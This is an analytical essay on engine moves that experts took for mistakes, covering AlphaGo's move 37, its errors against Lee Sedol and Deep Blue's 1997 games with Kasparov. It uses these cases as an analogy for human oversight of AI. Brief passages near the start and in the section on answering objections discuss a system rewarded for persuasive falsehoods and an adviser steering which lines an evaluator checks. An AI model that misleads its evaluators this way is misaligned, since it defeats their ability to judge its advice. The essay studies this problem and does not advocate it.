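# Superhuman game moves that looked like mistakes, and teaching machine-discovered concepts to human experts

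## How a good move can look like a mistake

Computer programs play chess and Go far better than any person. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Strong players study with such programs, which they call engines, and occasionally an engine plays a move that they take for a blunder. Some of these moves really were blunders, but players generally came to accept others as good, most famously AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee.

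*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess. White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a poorly sheltered Black king. Most players would capture on the square h5 with a rook and keep attacking. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1, on White's back row, and starts shifting its pieces towards the other side of the board. This plan is slow, takes pressure off the Black king and gives Black time to prepare, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

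Suppose a player has to decide whether to follow this advice. The engine is the adviser, and the player is the evaluator, who must judge whether the move is good. Everything the evaluator has learned about attacking a weak king counts against the queen move. An evaluator who relies on that experience will reject a good move, but one who simply defers to the adviser will also accept its bad moves. The questions are whether an adviser can make a correct insight convincing when it looks wrong, and whether the insights that convince people tend to be correct.

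People who oversee AI systems face the same difficulty. Developers train many systems partly on human approval. If people reward what convinces them, a system will be rewarded more for a plausible falsehood than for a truth that looks false, unless it can convince them of the truth. Chess is convenient for studying this problem because, as Schut and colleagues point out, checking whether an idea works is much easier in chess than in science or medicine.

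### What Go and chess players look for

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid. A stone never moves, and it leaves the board only if the opponent occupies every empty point next to its group. At the end, players score points for the area they control, and White gets a few extra for moving second. The higher score wins, and a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

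Go players count lines from the edge inwards. Territory takes the fewest stones to enclose in the corners, where two edges already form part of the boundary, more along the sides, and the most in the centre. A stone on the third line secures territory along the side, while one on the fourth gives up some of that security for influence over the centre. A stone on the second line gains too little, and one on the fifth usually leaves the opponent room to take the side underneath it, so an early fifth-line move looks like a beginner's error. Experts have revised such views before. In the 1930s the Japanese professionals Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen challenged the neglect of the centre, even opening games on the middle point of the board, and later theory includes only some of their ideas.

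These habits are stand-ins for the real aim, which is to win. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, describes a case where AlphaGo pursued that aim without following one of them. Human observers expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory. AlphaGo's objective was only to win. Its play did not show the expected early lead, and professionals thought it was making mistakes.

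The aim in chess is checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot stop. Players roughly measure material by points: a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and the queen 9. Giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop therefore loses three points. Players also guard the king closely, usually behind a row of unmoved pawns, because one successful attack ends the game whatever the material count. Written moves name the piece and the square it goes to, so Qc1 means "queen to c1" and Rxh5 means "rook captures on h5". The kingside is the half of the board where the kings start, and the queenside is the other half.

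### How an engine chooses a move

AlphaZero is a good example because its design has few parts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability of being chosen, called the move's prior because it comes before any looking ahead. The value output estimates the likely result as a number from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. AlphaGo had separate networks for these jobs, but the names "policy network" and "value network" are used for both designs.

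To choose a move, the program uses both outputs in a tree search, in this case Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It runs many short simulations from the current position, each following one line (a sequence of moves and replies). At every step it favours moves that have a high prior, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. When a line reaches a position that the search has not examined before, the value network scores that position, and the search includes the score in the average of every move that led there. In a serious game, the program then plays the move with the most visits.

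The search can overturn the prior. Suppose the prior is 40% for a natural capture and 1% for a quiet queen move. Nearly all the early simulations go to the capture. If the capture's average value falls as the search finds good replies to it, and a rare visit to the queen move returns a higher value, later simulations shift towards the queen move until it overtakes the capture.

AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself. Training moved the network's priors towards the visit counts of the search and its values towards the results of the games. According to Plaat's textbook on game programs, *Learning to Play* (2026), DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network on 160,000 games between strong human players. AlphaGo's priors therefore began as predictions of what an expert would play.

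Deep Blue and the 2016 version of the chess engine Stockfish have an older design. They scored positions by features that grandmasters had helped to define, such as material and king safety, and searched far more positions than AlphaZero does. When Stockfish played AlphaZero, it examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. Later versions of Stockfish use a neural network too.

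Both players and engines have Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength in which only the differences carry meaning. A difference predicts the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the International Chess Federation, gives a close approximation:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the stronger player's rating lead. For a lead of 75, the power of ten is about 0.65, so the expected score is 1/1.65, or about 61 points from 100 games. FIDE's official rounded table (2023) gives 0.60 for leads of 69 to 76. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the AlphaZero study, mistakenly gives 0.68 for a 75-point gap between two versions of the program, since a score of 0.68 requires a lead of at least 130.

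Plaat estimates that tree search adds about 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came between AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network without search would win about one game in 100,000 against the full program. So much of the program's strength comes from looking ahead that we can't assume every strong move has a compact, teachable idea behind it.

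### Why a sound move surprises an expert

Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play, and each would surprise an expert for a different reason.

A good move may look like a mistake only because the machine calculated further. People save effort by dropping a line as soon as it contains a move that looks bad. A participant in *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that professionals miss some good lines this way, because they stop at the first "obviously bad" move when the line needs a couple of them before it works. These experts aren't missing a concept and may only need to see the rest of the line. Engines of the older design probably often surprised people for this reason, since their criteria for a good position came largely from grandmasters.

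A machine may also use a familiar idea in a position where people would not look for it. Every grandmaster knows how to regroup pieces, but Qc1 is odd because it regroups them when the enemy king is exposed and the attackers are already in place. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people learn to expect certain ideas in certain positions, and that AlphaZero did not inherit these expectations because it learned without human games.

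Or the machine may be using an idea that humans lack. This is the hardest of the three explanations to establish, because any description of the idea has to use existing words and so will resemble something familiar. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they use "superhuman knowledge" for both ideas that humans lack and new ways of reasoning with ideas they have. The distinction between the two may not be sharp, since a sufficiently strange use of an old idea is hard to tell from a new one.

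The remaining possibility is that the move is bad. During a game, a bad move can look exactly like one based on deep calculation or a new idea, and the evaluator's surprise does not help tell them apart.

### How an evaluator comes to accept a move

An evaluator who doubts a move can come to accept it because of the game's result, a concrete answer to each objection, the adviser's track record, or an understanding that also applies to new positions. Any of these can also lead an evaluator to accept a bad move, though some do so more easily than others.

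A game's result is the simplest evidence of whether a strange move was good, but a single result is also the weakest. A game of Go often runs to a couple of hundred moves, and the stronger player would frequently have won without the strange one. Even a 75-point Elo advantage takes nearly 90 games to show up clearly, meaning an average score two standard errors above one half, assuming no draws. Engines can play that many games from a single position, which makes the combined result good evidence, but a person watching one match sees far fewer games.

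Answering objections tests the move itself. The evaluator names the reply that seems to refute it, the adviser shows the line that deals with that reply, and they continue until the evaluator has no more replies to try. In chess this can be conclusive, because a line may end in checkmate or an undisputed gain of material. Go has no such sudden death, as Plaat notes, and the effect of a stone often lies further ahead than anyone can read. The evaluator must then judge the last position of the line, which takes the same kind of judgement that was in question at the start. There are also too many lines to check, since a typical Go position offers about 250 moves, and one move and one reply already make more than 60,000 combinations. The evaluator will check only a handful of these, and an adviser who wants to mislead can influence which ones.

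People can trust a move because of the program's track record without understanding the move. The Future of Life Institute argues that people who would have played something other than AlphaGo's choice should conclude that they overrated their own move or underrated AlphaGo's. AlphaGo's play was not perfect, but human professionals could not tell where it fell short. This rule is hard to fault for betting on a single move, but a rating is an average over many positions, and the program may handle this kind of position badly. Trust in a strong program also changes which moves people are willing to consider. DeepMind (2017) quotes the world champion Zhou Ruiyang on the effect of AlphaGo: "no move is impossible to play anymore". That freedom helps players discover new moves, but it also makes them less likely to rule out bad ones.

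An adviser's record also reflects how its moves turn out when the adviser plays the follow-up itself. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) found that conventional chess engines made poor partners for weaker engines in collaborative forms of chess. Agents designed to play with a weaker partner did better, despite being worse at ordinary chess. A move that is best for a player who will find the follow-up can be a poor choice for one who won't. An evaluator who rejects such a move may therefore be right about their own prospects but wrong about the position.

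The most demanding route is understanding that carries over to new problems. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, made this a criterion for machines in 1988, when he reserved the term "ultrastrong" for machine learning that can teach people what it has found. Plaat places AlphaGo in Michie's lowest class, "weak", which covers systems that improve with data but don't provide an explanation. To test for understanding, Schut and colleagues gave four grandmasters puzzles, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and then gave them unseen puzzles built on the same concepts.

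New problems are needed to test an explanation because it can feel satisfying and still be empty. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant dismisses the accounts of move 37 as "just-so" stories that people put together afterward, and such a story would not help a player in a new position. But success on new positions shows only that the player has learned what the engine does. The correct answers to the grandmasters' puzzles were AlphaZero's own choices, so a player who had learned one of its errors would have scored just as well.

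## AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol

Lee and AlphaGo played the second game of their match in Seoul on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first game and now played Black, the side that moves first. After 36 moves, Lee had several loosely spaced white stones along the right side of the board, the newest on the fourth line near the middle of that side. AlphaGo replied with a black stone on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's new stone and towards the centre.

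### The rule that the move broke

Go players call such a move a shoulder hit. The attacker presses a stone from above, the defender usually pushes along the side, and the two build parallel rows. The defender's row encloses the points between it and the edge, while the attacker's row faces the centre, where it may help in later fights or border a larger territory.

A shoulder hit is usually played against a stone on the third line, and the defender then gets two points of territory under each stone in the row. Against a stone on the fourth line, the defender gets three, which players generally thought was too much to give away for influence in the centre.

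Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, connected move 37 with two earlier AlphaGo moves that had also looked odd. At move 13, AlphaGo broke off a sequence in the lower right and played at the top, although professionals would normally have extended along the bottom first. At move 15, it threatened to cut two white stones apart, a threat players usually save for much later. AlphaGo added a stone on the bottom at move 29, and in Kierulf's view the shoulder hit at move 37 then made the whole arrangement work. AlphaGo even ended up with ten points of territory there.

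High moves like this had some precedent. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread that Go players wrote during the game, Robert Jasiek pointed out that the professional Takemiya had played on the sixth line to limit an opponent's framework, even though this gave the opponent fourth-line territory. Jasiek thought Takemiya would approve of AlphaGo's move. If he was right, move 37 was a familiar technique used where most players had learned not to consider it, which makes it harder to argue that AlphaGo had an idea humans lacked.

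### How Redmond, Fan and Lee reacted

Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional (the highest rank), commentated in English with Chris Garlock, the managing editor of the American Go E-Journal. The move surprised the commentators, and Dean (2026) writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that they said almost unanimously that no human would play it. Conn (2016), in *The Human Dethroning Continues*, reported on the day of the game that many commentators had suspected errors in AlphaGo's surprise moves, which later turned out to help the program. Redmond said afterwards, about the whole game, that AlphaGo had played "dangerous looking moves, then actually made them work", which suggests that how the moves turned out did much to persuade him.

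Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015. *The Move That No Human Would Play* (2016) quotes Fan saying "It's not a human move" and, shortly after, "So beautiful".

Lee took an unusually long time to reply. Dean gives "more than 12 minutes", while Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, gives 15. Neither cites the match clock, so "more than 12 minutes", which is consistent with both, is the safer figure. Each player had two hours before overtime, so Lee spent at least a tenth of his on one move. At the press conference that evening, Lee was "speechless" and described AlphaGo's play as nearly perfect. On Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo*, Lee says he had thought the program was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

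None of these remarks explains why the move was good. Redmond gave that verdict after AlphaGo had won the game. Fan's "beautiful" is some evidence because he is an expert, but the move had also looked wrong to experts.

### What "1 in 10,000" means

In a post at the end of the match, Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. Some accounts misreport this as AlphaGo's chance of winning, which a different part of the program calculates. Google DeepMind's page gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which a reader could mistake for the chance that AlphaGo would choose it.

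The number is the move's prior, meaning the probability the policy network assigned to it. As Dean explains, DeepMind had trained that network to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on an online Go server. "A human" therefore means a player like those on the server, and Lee might have been more or less likely to find the move. The number is also an estimate rather than a count of how often people had played the move. The exact position had almost certainly never come up before, so the network was extrapolating from similar positions.

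The prior is low even compared with random play. The board had 325 empty points, so someone choosing among them at random would have played move 37 about once in 325 attempts. The network estimated that a strong player was about thirty times less likely than that to play there. Strong players had evidently learned to avoid such moves, but this doesn't make the move good, since most moves they avoid are bad.

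### How the search could find the move

If AlphaGo had simply followed its policy network, it would almost never have played move 37. The search had to overrule the prior. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, set out the rule that decides which move each simulation follows. The program gives every legal move a score and follows the move with the highest one:

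score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, and the rest of the formula is a bonus for moves worth exploring further. P is the move's prior, N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as the search visits this move and grows slowly as it visits others.

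As a hypothetical example, let c be 5, and suppose the search has made 40,000 visits without trying a move whose prior is 0.0001. That move's bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × √40,000, or 0.1. An untried move starts with a value of 0, midway between a loss and a win, so its total score is also 0.1. If the favourite has a prior of 0.4 and has received 30,000 of the visits, its bonus has shrunk to about 0.013. If the game is roughly even, the favourite's average value is close to zero, so the untried move now has the higher score and the search examines it.

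If the first visit returns a value of +0.2, the move's bonus halves to 0.05, but its score rises to 0.25 and the search visits it again immediately. The move will receive nearly all the later visits as long as its average value stays well above the favourite's. AlphaGo plays the most visited move, so this one still needs about 30,000 more visits to be chosen.

If the first visit returns −0.2 instead, the score drops to −0.15. With the favourite still near zero, the search would not return to the move until it had made about 640,000 visits in total. One misleading evaluation can therefore stop the search from ever revisiting a good move. Similarly, if the favourite's value were +0.3, the search would need about 360,000 visits before it first tried the improbable move.

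Bailey infers from AlphaGo's design that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome such a low prior. AlphaGo's values came from a value network, which scored positions directly, and from a fast, simple policy, which played some games out to the end. Since the fast policy had learned from human moves, Bailey also infers that the high value came mainly from the value network, which had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself. This second inference is plausible, but confirming it would require the search records from the game.

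Bailey also concludes that the move was not inevitable. Another copy of AlphaGo, trained in the same way, might never have explored such moves in its practice games and so never learned their value. Even the copy that played Lee might have failed to examine the move. Under the formula, an untried move's bonus keeps growing until the search reaches it, but the program might have had to play before then.

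### How good the move was

The best later evidence comes from KataGo, an open-source Go engine much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) gives KataGo's analysis of the game. KataGo would have played one other exchange (a move and its reply) before the same shoulder hit. By this standard, AlphaGo had the right idea but played it slightly too early.

KataGo is not a fully independent check on AlphaGo, because it also uses a tree search guided by neural networks and might make some of the same errors. Its ranking also doesn't show how much worse an ordinary move would have been. The second-best move may have been almost as good.

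Professional opinion of the move was favourable but more measured than its reputation suggests. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called the shoulder hit rare and intriguing, but praised Lee's answer to it even more highly. An thought that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. At the press conference, however, Lee could not name a point at which he had been ahead.

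The game lasted 211 moves, and other reviewers looked for its turning point much later than move 37. In Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a day-by-day log of the match, the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blames mistakes that Lee made in overtime, when he had to play each move within a minute. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reported that AlphaGo had outclassed Lee in the centre during the middle of the game. A fifth-line shoulder hit is meant to build influence towards the centre, so move 37 may have contributed to AlphaGo's success there. According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo was confident of winning from about halfway, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

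These accounts indicate that move 37 was sound, and possibly the best move available apart from the missing exchange. It did not decide the game, although Google DeepMind's page calls it "pivotal".

### AlphaGo's errors in games 4 and 5

Some of AlphaGo's suspicious-looking moves in this match really were mistakes. In game 4, on 13 March, it held a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee, who had White, then played move 78 in the middle of the board. According to Google's log, commentators considered this move brilliant and AlphaGo's reply, move 79, a mistake. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

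Google put the chance that a human would play move 78 at 1 in 10,000 as well, which suggests one explanation for AlphaGo's collapse. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which neglects lines of play that look irrelevant and occasionally misses one that matters.

The formula shows how this can happen. In the illustration, a move with a prior of 0.0001 had a bonus of 0.1 after 40,000 visits to the position. Deeper in a line, the search may have visited a position only 400 times, which gives a move with the same prior a bonus of 0.01. The search can easily leave an improbable reply unexamined until the opponent plays it.

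This would explain why AlphaGo did not foresee move 78. It is less clear why AlphaGo then answered it badly, since its search started from the position after that move. Perhaps the right answer depended on another improbable move later in the sequence.

If the mistake was move 79, AlphaGo probably had a better answer to Lee's move 78, which players came to call "God's Touch". Some of that move's fame may be due to AlphaGo's failure to find the better answer. The result of a game can make a human's move look better, just as it can a machine's.

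AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning did not show that it was losing until several moves later. It then made plainly bad moves, including some that wasted its own ko threats. A ko is a shape in which the players could recapture the same stone forever, so the rules make a player move elsewhere before retaking. A ko threat is a move elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, and players save these threats for when they need them.

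Game 5 is harder to judge. AlphaGo, now playing White, cut off some black stones with move 48, and a complicated fight followed. Redmond thought the move looked like a mistake, similar to the one in game 4. In its log, Google left open whether it was an error or a creative new move.

*Challenge Match*, the commentary Fan wrote with access to AlphaGo's data, places the crisis ten moves later. By move 57 many live commentators had found a problem for Black. AlphaGo could have connected its stones with a severe threat. Instead, it played elsewhere in the fight at move 58, Lee answered, and the white group died.

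Fan calls the choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, and concedes that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game. But AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances barely changed, and Fan concludes that the program was not confused as it had been in game 4. Black could have refuted White's move 60 earlier, but the same refutation now allowed the dead stones to come back to life. White made a large profit at the bottom, and AlphaGo's estimate rose from 56% at move 26 to above 70% by move 68.

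The steady estimate is weak evidence that move 58 was acceptable, because the estimate had not reflected the mistake in game 4 either. White's later profit is stronger evidence that the move was a mistake, because that profit depended on the stones AlphaGo had given up. AlphaGo seems to have misplayed the fight without falling behind in the game.

At move 79, Lee retreated to safety instead of running out into the centre. Fan suggests that the unexpected gain had given Lee a false sense of being ahead, which may have led to the retreat, though Fan can only guess at Lee's state of mind. After White's reply, AlphaGo's estimate was 76%. A player who correctly spots a local blunder can still misjudge the whole board.

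### What commentators could have used at the time

Neither surprise nor a low prior probability distinguished the good moves from the bad ones. Google estimated the same prior probability for move 37 and for Lee's move 78.

The commentators could not see AlphaGo's own estimate during the games. In game 4 it would have misled them, because they recognised the mistake before the estimate reflected it. Hassabis had warned after game 2 that the estimate was "not always correct". According to Conn, he also admitted that the DeepMind team had not been very confident in the middle of that game, even though the program's estimate was high.

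A more useful sign was whether critics backed an objection with a concrete sequence of moves. The objection to move 37 rested on a general principle about the fifth line. Nobody in these accounts offers a sequence that would have punished the move, and Lee did not play one after thinking for more than 12 minutes. In game 5, by contrast, the fight was about which stones would live. Commentators could read out the main sequences and see that AlphaGo had let a group die when it could have fought on.

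This test has limits. Professionals cannot read an open position to the end, so their failure to find a refutation of move 37 was only mild evidence in its favour. Finding a line that wins some stones also doesn't prove that the opponent's move was bad, because the opponent may have gained something in return, as game 5 showed. Still, the test would have correctly ranked the bad moves as more suspect than move 37.

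The program's next moves were a less reliable sign. After move 79 in game 4, it began to waste useful moves, which were hard to explain as part of a deep plan. But its moves also kept puzzling the commentators in game 2, which it won. Move 167 of that game looked to them like a blatant mistake that gave Lee a fighting chance. An Younggil suggested that a slack-looking move of this kind might instead mean that AlphaGo evaluated the game as won.

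A good explanation is a better guide because other players can check its claims against the board. Fan describes AlphaGo's move 40 in game 5, a jump that loosely linked White's groups on the left and right, as beyond the players' imagination. Yet they all agreed it was right once they saw it. Fan explains that the move limited Black at the top, increased White's potential on the left and began to surround the centre.

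AlphaGo's record was the riskiest basis for judging its strange moves. A commentator who had concluded from move 37 that such moves were good would also have trusted move 79 in game 4, which was a mistake. Still, the Korean professional Song Taegon said after game 4 that players had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad, and professionals later learned a good deal by studying engines.

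### Search or intuition

Thore Graepel, a co-author of the 2016 AlphaGo paper, returned to move 37 in "Don't be fooled: LLMs don't reason", a 2026 MIT Technology Review essay about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarized the essay in detail in *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026).

Graepel thinks AlphaGo found move 37 by searching through possible continuations, and that people who describe it as a flash of machine intuition misunderstand it. In his account, the policy network supplied the intuition and would have rejected the move. He compares the policy network and the search to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes as fast, effortless thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and argues that language models have only the fast kind.

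The low prior supports Graepel's view of the policy network. But the search relied heavily on the value network rather than playing every line out to the end of the game to prove that Black would win. The value network scores a position without looking ahead, so it could be called "intuition" just as reasonably as the policy network. If Bailey is right, the value network's learned judgement made the move attractive. It may have scored the position highly as soon as the stone was placed, or only after the search had followed a long line. Comparing the network's scores immediately after move 37 with those immediately after the more ordinary moves would help to settle this.

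Graepel acknowledges that search without the networks would have been hopeless, because Go has far too many lines of play. "Search and not intuition" is therefore too strong a summary of how AlphaGo found the move, since the search used one learned judgement to override another.

The essay's wider argument about language models does not follow from this history. Graepel complains that these models have no explicit record of what they believe, do not separate knowledge from reasoning, and often invent their explanations afterwards. The computer scientist David Duvenaud replied that all three complaints also apply to people. Graepel answered that people reason well when they use pen and paper and follow the scientific method. Duvenaud responded that language models could be given similar tools. Graepel also has a commercial interest in the question, having left Google DeepMind to start a company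 that *Metis Reasoning* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a new London AI lab.

In the essay, Graepel points out that AlphaGo's search tree recorded the moves it had examined and its evaluation of each. An adviser could use such a record to help convince a sceptical evaluator. DeepMind, for example, could have shown Redmond the replies AlphaGo predicted from Lee and the moves it would have played in response. This would have answered objections such as "but what if White plays here?", though Redmond would still have had to judge the final position, as with any line in Go.

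## Chess engine moves that grandmasters misread

Garry Kasparov asked IBM for the logs of Deep Blue's calculations in 1997, during the match he lost to it. He thought one of its moves in game 2 was too good for a computer, and suspected that a grandmaster had helped. A day earlier, Deep Blue had played a very bad move that his team reportedly took for a sign of deep calculation. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM released the logs only after decommissioning the machine. Most of the story can now be checked using those logs, both sides' recollections and much stronger engines.

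The match took place in New York that May. Kasparov won the first of six games, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last.

### The bug in game 1

Towards the end of game 1, Kasparov had a rook and a bishop against Deep Blue's two rooks. By the usual point count he was slightly behind, but two of his pawns stood side by side on f6 and g6, close to the far edge, where a pawn becomes a queen. Deep Blue played 44...Rd1 (the dots mark a move by Black), which put a rook on White's back row but did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov pushed a pawn to g7, and the IBM team resigned for the machine.

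The obvious alternative was the check 44...Rf5+. The English grandmaster John Nunn, in notes reprinted in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014), shows that White still wins after it. But Kasparov would have had to move his king to the right square, give up his bishop and escape a long series of checks, and Nunn's main line runs for another 14 moves.

In the popular account, from the statistician Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, Kasparov could not understand why Deep Blue had declined to prolong the game. He concluded that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence" (quoted in Boyd, 2015). On this reading, Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to find that the check would lose too.

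Deep Blue's builders attribute the move to a bug. The engineer Murray Campbell told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the machine had been calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible, but that a bug made it play a random one instead at the last second. His colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu agrees in the book *Behind Deep Blue*. According to the passage quoted in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the machine would have given the check without the bug, which the team fixed that night.

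Nobody seriously disputes the bug, but its effect on Kasparov is disputed. Campbell had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up analysing the move, and offered its effect on Kasparov as a theory. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard passed on a flat denial to Foo that the move had affected Kasparov or his later play. Some retellings also confuse two different moves. In a 2012 article for *Wired*, Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising "an incredibly refined move" and then reports that the move was the result of a bug, but Seirawan was talking about a different move, from game 2.

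### The pawns that Deep Blue left alone

Before White's 36th move in game 2, material was equal. Deep Blue, playing White, had more room, and Black's pieces were cramped behind a wall of pawns. White's queen could go to b6, deep in Black's position, and soon win two pawns. The Independent reported that the grandmasters watching predicted this plan.

Deep Blue instead played 36.axb5, exchanging a pair of pawns. After Black recaptured, it played 37.Be4, which blocked Black's pawn on e5. According to Nunn's notes, if White spends time taking pawns, Black pushes the e-pawn, brings the queen to e5 behind it, and gets real threats in return for the two lost pawns. With the e-pawn blocked, Black can only wait while White's queen and rooks come in along the side.

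Chess programs of the 1990s were not expected to play this way. Müller and Schaeffer (2018) write in *Man Versus Machine* that most of them would rarely let positional considerations outweigh a pawn. Nunn noted that most computers, including the commercial engines Fritz and Hiarcs, readily took the material. Kasparov had counted on that. According to Greengard, Kasparov used to set traps that always worked against computers, and he had set one here.

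Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that after game 3 Kasparov publicly called 37.Be4 a move only the world's top players could find and suggested that people might have been choosing Deep Blue's moves. IBM denied this.

Schaeffer and Plaat say the explanation was obvious to anyone who wrote chess programs. Deep Blue normally took about three minutes over a move but spent roughly 15 on this one. It first preferred the queen move, but that move's score fell as the search went deeper and accounted for Black's compensation. The bishop move kept the gains without the drawbacks, and Deep Blue could find all of this within the range of its search.

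The logs support the same conclusion, but a reader commenting on *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Albert Silver, 2015) objects that IBM could have edited them before publication, and that only a demonstration on the original machine would have settled the question. IBM had taken the machine apart, so no demonstration was possible. Silver found that the three leading engines of 2015 all chose 36.axb5, a check that does not depend on IBM's honesty. This doesn't prove that Deep Blue found the move unaided, but it removes the reason for thinking that a machine couldn't.

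The same engines also suggest that Deep Blue's move was one of several strong options. Komodo 8, one of the three, put White's advantage after 36.axb5 at 0.84 of a pawn. It rated the queen move that everyone had expected just as highly, provided White followed it with the bishop move instead of going after pawns. White could even take one pawn first and keep a large advantage, provided the queen then went to c6 instead of taking the next pawn.

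### A resignation in a position that was probably drawn

Eight moves later Kasparov was in serious trouble. He checked with his queen, and Deep Blue moved its king to f1, towards the centre, when the corner would have been safer. Deep Blue then attacked his queen with 45.Ra6, and he resigned.

Exchanging queens would have lost, but Black could have played 45...Qe3, leaving the bishop on d6 to be taken and going after the exposed white king. In the main line, White takes the bishop, Black brings a rook to e8, and the black queen starts giving checks that the king cannot escape, which leads to a draw by repetition.

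Albert Silver's *Komodo 8* (2014) reproduces Deep Blue's log for 45.Ra6, which lists a queen exchange as the expected continuation and rates the machine's position 1.62 pawns ahead. Schaeffer and Plaat say the drawing line went slightly beyond Deep Blue's search. The Komodo 8 engine took about four seconds to lower its evaluation of White's advantage from roughly two pawns to 0.4.

People did not find the draw easily either. A participant in the forum thread *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2* recalls that several people spent all night using every computer they had to convince everyone else that the game was a draw. The Independent at first described Black as "totally helpless" at the end of the game. A few days later, its chess column printed the saving line and reported that the IBM team had tried 45...Qe3 on Deep Blue, which also evaluated it as a draw.

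That verdict is still not entirely certain. MikeGL, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, cites a 2007 line in which White first checks with the queen on d7, later pushes the d-pawn, and escapes the checks. Another participant answers with a quiet pawn move for Black and believes that all the lines after it are drawn. A run posted by FireDragon761138 (2025), in *Hi... I'm working on engine research*, puts White's advantage at 2.69 pawns before the mistake and 0.84 after it, which a careful defender may or may not survive. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position "possibly drawn". Still, 45.Ra6 clearly gave up most of White's winning advantage, and Kasparov should have played on.

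Kasparov explained in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking* why he resigned without working out the drawing line, and the forum user Leto copied out the passage in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*. Kasparov had noticed that he could give up the bishop for some checks. But computers are very good at long sequences of checks, and this one had just played superbly, so he found it inconceivable that it would let its king be chased into a draw. He was sure he would not have resigned against a human player.

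Kasparov relied on Deep Blue's record instead of analyzing the position, and the record he had in mind consisted mostly of one game. IBM had not let him see any of Deep Blue's games before the match. He writes that if he had seen a single move like 37.Be4 beforehand, his reactions would have been completely different. He began the match with a general idea of how computers play, found on move 37 that it was wrong, and replaced it with the mistaken belief that Deep Blue did not make simple mistakes.

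### Good moves, bad moves and suspicion

If the popular account of game 1 is true, a fault was mistaken for deep play in one case and a good move for cheating in the other. Grandmasters saw at once that 37.Be4 was strong, so the problem wasn't simply that experts couldn't tell good moves from bad ones. Kasparov suspected human involvement because he understood the move so well and might have played it himself. The rook move in game 1 had no purpose that anyone could see, so people could imagine one beyond human understanding.

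This result is awkward for an adviser who wants to be believed. Experts may suspect that an idea they can follow was borrowed, and may give too much credit to one they can't. I trust the first claim much more, because the second rests on a story that Kasparov denies.

Deep Blue also seems to have received extra praise for playing like a human. Earlier in game 2 it had played 26.f4, opening a second front on the kingside while Black was tied up on the other wing. Nunn called this stunning for a computer, since human players know the technique well and none of the home programs he tested found the move in time. Two engines rated 26.f4 less highly than the grandmaster did. Komodo 8 preferred a slower bishop move, and in FireDragon761138's run, White's advantage drops from 0.89 to 0.51 of a pawn after 26.f4. The exact numbers from that run are unreliable because the engine spent less than two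 seconds on the position.

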